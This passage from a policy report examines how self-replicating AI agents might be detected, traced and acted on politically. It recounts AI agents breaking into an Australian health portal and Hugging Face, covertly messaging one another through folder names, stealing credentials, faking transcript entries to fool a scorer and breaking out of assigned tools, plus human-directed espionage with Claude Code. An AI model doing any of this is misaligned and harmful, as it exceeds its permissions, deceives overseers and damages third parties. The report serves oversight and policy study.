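The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one detection does not affect the next. In practice, p varies widely between a bank's servers and a television box, and a replicator would survive longest where p is lowest. Nobody has measured p for a replicator in the wild because there is no confirmed case, so the closest evidence comes from computer break-ins.

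### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with summary data on Australian health spending. The agent did not replicate, but documents later tabled in parliament show how long each party took to notice. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the unauthorized access and apologized for its response.

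The agent had a harmless task. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying the agent was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figure, it discovered a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read internal files and wrote new ones.

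The table shows the sequence in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The dates up to September 19 come from Information Age, and the last comes from a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in | 54 |
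| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the national cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

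Most news reports, including The Straits Times's, date the break-in to June 18. It happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States, so both dates are correct. The time difference may also explain why TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts OpenAI's discovery on August 11. The 84-day delay in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* runs from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email, but the actual interval was just under 83 days. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives July 18, which conflicts with OpenAI's statement.

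OpenAI took 54 of the 97 days to discover the break-in and another 29 to tell the agency. The public heard 14 days after that. The first delay is the most relevant to detection. OpenAI had a record of the agent's actions from the start but found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search old runs. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find it.

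The Australian government did not notice the break-in during the 83 days before the email. Albanese said an inquiry would examine why its systems had not detected it. One likely reason is that the portal was an old system holding data of little value. Information Age reported in September that the responsible minister had asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected government platform. A replicator would also have the best chance of surviving on neglected machines like this.

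A single case gives little information about p, the daily chance that a victim notices, but it makes high values unlikely. If Services Australia had had a 5 percent chance of noticing the intrusion each day, it would have gone 83 days without noticing only about 1 percent of the time. With a 1 percent daily chance, it would have done so 43 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the agent was active only briefly, and a copy that kept running would give its victim more to notice.

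The second delay was OpenAI's choice. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the Sydney hearing that the company had learned to inform people even when it had incomplete information, according to The Straits Times.

Much of the third delay happened inside the government. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. Tom's Hardware reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, conceded that the agency could handle the inbox better and said that the inbox attracted hoaxes. Specialists then took until September 15 to confirm the flaw, and the agency rated the incident as low-impact.

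The AI Safety Institute heard of the break-in only after somebody in Gallagher's office asked the agency's security chief whether he had contacted the institute. He had not, because his team had focused on verifying the flaw and securing the system. The agency treated the break-in as a cybersecurity problem even though the email named an OpenAI model. A hosting company that found an unexplained program on a server would have even less reason to call an AI institute.

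OpenAI's account of the damage also changed. Its September 10 email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems). Its September 28 statement, as quoted by IT-Online, said the model had retrieved credentials. According to WBOI, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed its officials on September 22. So the government depended on OpenAI to learn both that the break-in had happened and how far it had gone. If an open-weight model had done the same from a hijacked computer, nobody would have notified the government.

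Detection at OpenAI has probably improved since then. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff at once. The News International reports that OpenAI also informed the state of New South Wales of another break-in within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but the improvement applies only to models that run where OpenAI can watch them.

### When a developer knows and the public does not

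Other incidents have also taken months to become public. Anthropic disclosed its models' three break-ins on July 30, and Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests went back to April, so the longest delay was between three and four months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, an AFP report, says Google's Gemini model got into several systems by guessing login details but gives no dates, so the delay there is unknown.

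In the German wiki case, someone outside OpenAI had noticed the agents by June, but the public learned about them only when Reuters reported on them around the start of September. Activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, and the independent researchers concluded that the company had probably found its agents and shut them down. Nolan reports that OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer.

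On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents, together with six reports. The Medicare break-in was not among them, although the company had known about it for a month. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Some delay in publishing is defensible, since announcing a flaw before the victim has repaired it invites other attackers, but that doesn't justify waiting 29 days to tell the victim.

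These delays also affect whether replication leads to research money. If a developer discovers a replicator and quietly shuts it down, legislators never hear about it. Requiring developers to report replicators therefore matters almost as much as detecting them.

### Who would have to report a replicator

The European Union has the clearest reporting requirement in force. Nolan explains that under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

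An Australian 15-day reporting rule that covered the Medicare break-in would have required OpenAI to report it by August 27, two weeks before the company sent the email. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the break-in, because the deadline runs from the day a company learns of an incident.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American laws passed so far would not cover incidents like those at OpenAI. The laws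 would probably not cover a replicator that quietly used other people's computers either.

Australia had no reporting duty in 2026, so developers could decide whether to notify anyone. On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare break-in. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require AI companies to report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents and would create a regulator to enforce the rules, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendation itself is more cautious and asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, but the length of the deadline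 is still unclear.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law. Their support makes a law more likely to pass, but they are the companies best able to comply, since they can search their own logs.

All of these duties fall on companies that develop AI models, so they poorly suit a replicator that nobody operates. They would work best if a hosted model started copying its files or weights from a developer's own servers, because the developer could see this and would have to report it if the incident met the law's definition. They would work less well for an agent-file replicator that a customer had abandoned, because the provider might see only an account making unusual requests and never learn that it had anything to report.

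With an open-weight model, the developer has nothing to search and usually no way of knowing that an incident has occurred. Someone who launched a self-copying model on purpose would be unlikely to report it. The model may also be too small for the law to apply. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Training usually takes an estimated six calculations per parameter for every token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters, like the one in Palisade's chain of copies, would have to be trained on about 62 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. A model small enough to fit on a television box would need even more.

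Some victims have a legal duty to report attacks. EU cybersecurity rules, for example, give operators of essential services 24 hours to send an early warning after they become aware of a significant incident. A hospital or power company that found a replicator on its servers would have to tell the authorities, even if it didn't know an AI was involved. The owner of a hijacked television box has no such duty, so the first report of a replicator on household devices would probably come from a security researcher whose decoy had caught a copy.

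## Whether it could be traced to an AI and its source

A researcher whose decoy catches a copy would have a few files, a list of the commands the intruder ran and the network address it came from. That is enough to publish a warning, but ministers and legislators would also want to know whether the intruder was an AI or a person using automated tools, which model it was, who developed or launched it, and whether anyone meant it to spread.

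### The evidence for each answer

| Question | Most useful evidence | How investigators lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI act, or a person with automated tools? | The agent's logs, including its written reasoning; the pace and variety of its commands | The copy deletes its logs, or a person types some of the commands |
| Which model was it? | Weights on a captured machine; a provider's request records | The machine holds only agent files, or the provider keeps no records |
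| Who developed or launched it? | Payments, account details, the address of the first copy | The launcher uses stolen cards and logins, or owners wipe the machines in between |
| Did anyone intend the spread? | The launcher's prompts, the agent's reasoning, the model's training records | The prompts stay on the launcher's computer, or later copies rewrite them |

An AI that breaks into a computer uses mostly the same techniques as a human intruder. In the Hugging Face attack, according to SANS Internet Storm Center, only the operator's speed and autonomy were new. Speed alone is weak evidence of an AI, since ordinary attack scripts are also fast. In an invented example, AI agents carry out 1 in 100 of the intrusions a security firm investigates, and a pattern of fast, varied commands appears in 90 percent of the AI intrusions and 5 percent of the others. An intrusion with this pattern would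 have only a 15 percent chance of being an AI's work, since 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.15.

The firm might also recover a log in which the intruder reasons in writing before each step, as language-model agents do. If such logs turn up in 80 percent of AI intrusions and 1 in 1,000 other intrusions, and the two signs are independent, finding one raises the probability that the intruder was an AI above 99 percent. A recovered log is therefore much stronger evidence than any measurement of the attacker's speed.

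### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigators had to answer the same four questions about the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and they had unusually good evidence.

The incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR published on August 26, that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. On July 8, some of them discovered that they could send one another messages through the names of folders they created in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

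The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report describes what followed. On July 10, an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers expose files and then run commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which ended on July 13 when Hugging Face cut off their access.

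Hugging Face detected the attack itself, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which explains how it recovered the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had hijacked and used as a base. The logs covered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. Commercial models refused to analyze the attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

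In its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), Hugging Face was sure that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack. It did not know which model had powered the agents, or whether that model was a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. It reported the attack to the police.

OpenAI did not recognize its own agents in this description. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials,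 Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

Patrowl's *AI Agent Incident OpenAI x Hugging Face* (2026) relays a different version from Reuters, whose sources said OpenAI's security team made the connection when it read Hugging Face's July 16 post. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. Outsiders can't tell which date is right without OpenAI's internal records.

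Luck played a large part in the discovery. The July 19 alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, separately from the Hugging Face attack. If those agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection. It had also missed an earlier chance on June 27, when its responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but decided that the run did not have to stop.

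### What the developer's records added

Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face could answer only one of the four questions:

| Question | Hugging Face's answer on July 16 | Answer with OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| AI or person? | An autonomous AI agent system | The same |
| Which model? | Unknown | An unreleased internal model (about 95 percent of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5 percent) |
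| Who developed or launched it? | Unknown | OpenAI, for an internal test |
| Did anyone intend the attack? | Unknown | No; the instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw in its own target |

Outsiders had some evidence of their own. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyzes more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. Such files are better evidence of how an attack was carried out than of who launched it. The Artifactory server's name pointed to OpenAI, but it would also have appeared if a criminal had broken into OpenAI and attacked from there.

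The records also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation when it came forward on July 21. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. So even with a detailed log of an AI's actions, investigators can infer a plausible motive that is at least partly wrong.

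The investigation had limits that would matter more if the company were less cooperative. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and agreed the dates and questions with the company beforehand. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published text. The researchers say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the internal model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

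The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In about 7 percent of them, agents had faked some of the recorded commands or results. The fakes the researchers found were small tests of ways to fool the automated scorer, but the researchers could not rule out more convincing ones that they had missed. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

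In late July, shortly before it agreed on these terms with OpenAI, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data. Such access would answer most of the objections to the OpenAI investigation, but it is possible only if a developer has the records.

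### A replicator with no developer to ask

At Hugging Face, the attack used closed models and the defense used open-weight ones, the opposite of what Sophos, a security company, says had been predicted. The attack's use of closed models made attribution much easier than it would be for most replicators.

Suppose instead that a company in one country releases an open-weight model. Someone in a second country retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests and launches it as a replicator. Three weeks later, a decoy in a third country catches a copy with the weights and control software intact.

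Investigators could probably confirm within a day that they had found an AI, since they could run the model and watch it work. Comparing its weights with those of public models would identify the model family and show that someone had retrained it, but not who. The developer of the original model could confirm the match but add nothing else. A download site might have a list of visitors, but most of them would be innocent, and whoever launched the AI could have copied the file from another source.

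The investigators would then try to trace the copies back to the first machine. Each copy came from another infected computer, whose owner may have wiped it. If a chain had seven steps, like the longest on the Toronto test network, and each machine had an 80 percent chance of still holding usable records, investigators would have about a 21 percent chance of tracing the whole chain (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). They would also need help from the police in every country the chain passed through. Palisade's chain passed through four countries in an afternoon, and police requests for records abroad often take months.

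Palisade's experiment also shows that the model family can mislead investigators about who launched an AI. An investigator who found only the last copy would have seen a Chinese company's model, copied to India from a server in Finland. They could not have learned from the weights that a research group in Berkeley had launched it.

Investigators often trace attacks through human habits, such as the language of comments in the code or the hours when an attacker is active. These clues are weaker for a replicator, because a language model can write comments in any major language and work around the clock. If whoever launched the replicator rented the first server, the payment might be the best clue. But a stolen card would lead to its owner instead of the launcher, and a replicator that started on a hijacked machine would leave no payment to trace.

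Intent might be even harder to establish. If the captured copy held a prompt telling it to spread, investigators would still have to find out who wrote the prompt. At OpenAI, agents gave one another work. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. A replicator's later copies could be following instructions that an earlier copy wrote. The launcher's original instructions might have been harmless and might survive only on the first machine.

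An agent-file replicator would be easier to trace while it used a hosted model, because its requests would come from a named account. Even if the account were stolen, the requests would show what the agent was doing and perhaps what its first instructions were.

### When people give the orders

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. The attackers succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

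People chose the targets and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimates Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an attack and exploring the system it had entered, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

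AI did most of the work in the Claude Code attack, but the public story was about spies with a new tool. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes attackers who manipulated Claude Code. Nobody had ordered the Hugging Face attack, and there the headline named the AI instead, as in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The stories differed because humans had spent a few minutes deciding whom Claude would attack and why.

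A victim would have had trouble seeing those decisions. Anthropic could see them because the attackers' prompts passed through its servers. Its main evidence that Claude worked largely alone was the attack's pace, which peaked at several operations a second. That is too fast for a person typing each command, but the pace by itself doesn't establish who picked the targets. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of its own models, and it published no evidence for the claim that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It has continued to identify misusers, and its September 2026 report contains more than 30 labels like GTG-1002. Nobody can identify misusers this way when they run an open-weight model on a private computer.

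The same incident could also fit both explanations. If the operators of GTG-1002 had told their agents to copy themselves to every machine they captured, some copies might have kept running after the operators moved on. Governments could then disagree about whether it was espionage or a runaway AI, with evidence for both.

### What each wrong answer would lead to

If investigators misidentified a replicator on household devices, they would most likely take it for criminal malware. A security firm that finds a strange program on hijacked television boxes will compare it with Kimwolf and similar networks, because those are what it usually finds there. The response would be arrests, repairs and stricter rules for device makers. If the replicator was really an AI agent that its owner had forgotten, the police would be looking for a criminal who did not exist, and nobody would be studying why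 the agent kept copying itself.

Governments would be tempted to blame a foreign state if the weights came from a company based there. Schneier argues that the Hugging Face attack would have become an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. The response would include sanctions, limits on chip exports and more money for military cyber units. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, including Qwen and GLM, so an attacker in any country would have an obvious reason to use one. A government that assumed the attacker came from the same country as the model could punish the wrong country.

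If investigators blamed a careless laboratory, legislators would probably turn to containment rules, reporting duties and fines. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Intent would be a large obstacle, because the law mostly punishes people who knowingly access a computer without permission. Investigators might also be wrong to blame the laboratory. If a thief had stolen its model weights or a customer had launched the replicator, stricter rules for internal tests would not have prevented the incident. Legislators who blame a company may expect it to pay for the research.

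Alignment research has the strongest claim to public money when investigators conclude that a model's training made it spread against its developer's wishes, but this conclusion also needs the most evidence. OpenAI could reach a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face attack because it had the training records. These showed that a model had been rewarded for breaking out of its assigned tools and that it did so more often as training went on. OpenAI also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An investigator with only a captured copy of the model could not have reconstructed any of this.

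The people involved would also have reasons to encourage a wrong answer about the source. Someone who launched a replicator on purpose could claim that it had escaped, and a laboratory whose model had escaped could blame a malicious user. These claims would be hard to disprove without the original prompts. Officials would have a stake in the answer too, because it affects which agencies receive money.

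### Identifiers and fingerprints

An agent identifier is a credential that an AI agent shows to the websites and services it uses. In a typical design, the company that hosts the agent uses a secret key to sign a short statement naming the model, the responsible account and the time. A website can check the signature with a matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can forge it. If the agent attacks the site, the site's owner reports the identifier to the host, which looks up the customer.

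Separate identifiers would have helped inside OpenAI. Because many agents used the same login for Artifactory, Wijk and colleagues had to match messages on the board with individual transcripts to find out which agent had done what. On the open internet, a replicator could leave out its identifier. Websites could refuse agents that lacked one, but they would first have to distinguish those agents from people using ordinary browsers.

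A replicator could also steal somebody else's identifier, as OpenAI's agents did when they used the credentials of real Hugging Face users. Identifiers might work better against an agent-file replicator that spread by accident. An agent that copied its whole folder would probably copy its identifier too, so every copy would be traceable to the original account. The host could then cancel the identifier and warn the owner.

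A model fingerprint identifies the model, not the running agent. The simplest kind compares weights. The correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers typically differs from zero by only about 1/√n, which is about 0.0002 for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Ordinary retraining changes each weight so little that the correlation with the original stays close to 1, which chance can't explain. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each makes little difference. Someone could hide the resemblance by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged, but investigators can often match the units again. Training a fresh model on the old one's answers would remove the resemblance in the weights altogether.

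Another kind of fingerprint works without access to the weights. Before release, the developer trains the model to give a specific odd reply to a secret phrase. An investigator who can message a suspicious copy can test it with the phrase. Further training may erase the reply, and the test doesn't work if the copy won't accept messages from strangers. A developer can also build a statistical pattern into a model's choice of words, but that pattern often depends on the software that runs the model, and the user of an open-weight model can replace that software.

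Fingerprints in the weights could identify who launched a self-copying AI only if each recipient had a slightly different version. That could work for a model that a developer licenses to a few dozen companies, since investigators could trace a leaked file to the company that received it. It would not work for a public model, because anyone can download the file under a false name or pass it on. Investigators who recovered a copy of a public model could identify its developer, but they would still need a payment record, a seized computer or an informant to find the person who launched it.

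## Whether it would alarm voters and legislators

Even if investigators traced a replicator to its source, few people outside computer security might care. Political scientists have long studied why some disasters lead to new laws while others drop out of the news. Most of their cases are hurricanes, oil spills and industrial accidents, which leave visible damage, whereas a replicator might leave almost none.

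### What turns an event into pressure

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful already or a sign of possible harm to come. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. A replicator would be rare and would certainly point to greater harm later, but it fits the other conditions less well. Spread that doubles every few weeks is not sudden, and the victims may have nothing in common except that they own a cheap television box. A developer may also know long before the public does, as OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for six weeks before the public did.

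Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy field. They can also mobilize interest groups, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. If an AI system copied itself across the internet, AI safety organizations would probably present it as the loss of control they had predicted. Companies that release open-weight models would have reason to call it a problem of badly secured devices.

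Two accidents in Birkland's book *After Disaster* had very different results. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, according to a summary from the book distributor Woodslane. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less, because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarized. The harm from a self-copying AI would also be invisible to most people. Polarization may be a smaller obstacle, because distrust of AI in 2026 crossed party lines.

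John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why a frightening event may not be enough to win funding. In his framework, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it, problems, policy proposals and politics develop in three separate streams, and a policy window is an often brief chance to join them. For research on replicators, somebody would need a proposal ready, with a price and an agency to run it, and a committee chair would have to want it while the legislature was sitting. When AI company leaders called for slower development in September 2026, the House of Representatives had one week left before its election break, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that people who miss a window "must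 bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

According to a course memo on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon also found that crises affect transportation policy more than health policy, partly because the damage from a transport disaster is concentrated. A plane crash kills 200 people in one place, while a disease may kill as many in separate hospitals over a month. A replicator that costs each of 10,000 computer owners a few dollars is more like the disease. Symbols and policymakers' own experiences, according to the memo, mostly reinforced existing concerns. A senator who already feared AI might therefore see a replicator as proof of the danger, while a skeptical colleague might see another botnet, a network of hijacked devices.

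Public attention also fades, in a pattern that *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) calls the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes confident that the government can solve it. People gradually realize what a solution would cost them, lose interest and turn to a newer problem. The old problem remains and occasionally regains attention.

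But Downs argued that programs created during the alarm almost always survive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up for its War on Poverty and which was still running after the public had moved on. Its successor agency closed in 1981. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of the theory and found that government organizational activity peaked during or just after the peak in public concern. The months after a discovery would therefore matter most for research money. A program created then could keep paying for research after most voters had forgotten the replicator, while one still in draft might never be funded.

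Even alarmed voters may reward cleanup more than research. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, county by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. On average, they did not reward it for spending on preparedness, although each dollar of that spending prevented about $15 in future damage.

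Removing copies from infected machines is like disaster relief, and research on preventing the next replicator is like preparedness. Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters treat the two differently, and most would apply here. Nobody can see the disaster that research prevented, and the benefit may come after the politician who paid for it has left office. They also note that relief is mostly direct payments, while preparedness is mainly a public good. But the owner of a hijacked television box would not get a check, so even the cleanup would probably win fewer votes than hurricane relief does.

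Later work is more encouraging about voters. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, from the 2035 Initiative, summarizes a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found more support for preparedness than legislators typically expect. Both findings could be right if voters value preparedness but don't notice who paid for it. A widely reported replicator would then help research by making the grants easier to explain.

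### How experts received the October warning

In October 2026, Anthropic published a post warning that small self-replicating models might be only months away. The response gave an early indication of how people might react. The post came out late on a Monday, and by Tuesday security experts were disagreeing about it in the press.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the paper interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the possibility was worth considering after three months of revelations about rogue AI, but cautioned against reading the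 post as a prediction. She said of the likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He accepted that Anthropic had tested its models under controlled conditions, but he thought a worm that could improvise its attacks and run on many devices without a central service might be hard to contain (Geo News, 2026).

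A confirmed replicator would settle Ji's question about whether such a thing can happen. It might not change Martin's mind, because a few slow copies on real television boxes would be close to what he has already said is no crisis. Li would presumably want to know whether anyone could remove the copies.

Others had suspected an AI company of overstating a threat before Martin did. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that spies had used Claude to automate their attacks, some researchers called the report marketing, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Tim Mitchell of Sophos thought defenders faced the same kinds of attack as before but had less time to respond. A developer that announced the first replicator would face the same suspicion, particularly if a competitor had made the model. People would find the news harder to dismiss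 if it came from a hospital that had lost the use of its computers.

The critics were specialists responding to an experiment, so their reactions are weak evidence of how voters would respond if an AI system actually copied itself across the internet. The scale of the copying would probably matter more than anything experts had said beforehand.

### A few slow copies on household devices

In the mildest case, a researcher finds 200 copies of a small model on television boxes in a dozen countries, and most of the owners notice nothing. If each box draws 10 watts, together they use about $8 of electricity a day at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour.

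The argument for expecting a response is that the first copies would be a warning of more dangerous ones. Anthropic calls slow replicators a "bellwether" for faster ones that could break into better-protected machines or steal access to hosted models, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026). A government that accepted this would respond to the trend even though the first copies did no real damage. News organizations would also have a simple, frightening story about an uncontrolled AI copying itself.

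Martin's argument applies most directly to this case. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also thought it was too soon to panic. One was more concerned about criminals using AI to speed up their existing work than about an AI roaming the internet. Legislators who heard this from security specialists would have a good excuse to wait.

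Robert Wiblin expects a shocking incident to move Congress, but even his mildest scenario involves more than self-copying. In it, another attack like the one on Hugging Face also demonstrates long-term power seeking or interrupts services that ordinary people use. Copies on television boxes would probably do neither. They would get headlines for a few days and might lead a testing institute to start a study with existing money, but a new appropriation is unlikely.

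### Thousands of copies stealing computing power

A larger replicator might run 5,000 copies of itself on hijacked servers, with each copy using one GPU. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour per GPU, so the stolen computing would be worth $120,000 to $240,000 a day. Cloud customers would see the charges on their bills, and universities would find that their experiments had slowed down.

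Cloud companies and universities have lobbyists, so these victims could organize more easily than the owners of television boxes. Birkland's research suggests that such groups would use the event to push for action. Li's worry would also be more pressing, since technicians might have to clean thousands of machines in many countries at once.

Legislators might still see nothing new in an AI system that copies itself. Criminals have hijacked servers to mine cryptocurrency for years, and governments have mostly treated that as a matter for the police. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat less novel than it seems.

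Both arguments are plausible, and the outcome may depend more on where the copies run than on how many there are. Fifty copies that slowed one hospital's computers could cause more alarm than 5,000 spread across cloud accounts. Hearings seem likely in either case, but legislators would fund research only if somebody persuaded them that better-secured servers would not solve the problem.

### Copies that resist removal and disrupt services

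In the most serious case, copies return after technicians delete them, and attempts to remove them take a payment network or a hospital system offline. The outage would affect many people at once, so it would meet almost any definition of a focusing event.

Wiblin's more severe scenarios include an AI that disables critical infrastructure and one that humans can't fully shut down. He thinks the days and weeks after such an event could be the most important in AI policy, and he urges people to prepare for political willingness to act that might be 10 or 100 times greater than now. Those multiples are guesses, but it is hard to dispute that willingness would increase.

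The skeptics doubt that such an event will happen soon, but none of them claims that society would ignore it. The expert who spoke to Live Science said that replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was not currently feasible because of the computing resources it would need. That argument is about how likely the event is, and it would no longer apply once such a model was copying itself.

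Legislators could respond strongly by banning superintelligence and still give research little money. Wiblin expects the simplest slogan, "ban superintelligence", to win, partly because many legislators who joined the debate would know little about AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would ban such systems. One criterion in the bill's definition of superintelligence is the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. A replicator that resisted removal would give the bill's supporters a real example.

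### What American voters told pollsters

Americans already distrusted AI in 2026, but pollsters mostly asked them about data centers, the large buildings that house AI's computers. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes these as one of the only tangible signs of AI development and takes its figures from NBC's exit poll at the November midterm elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports another exit poll, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey.

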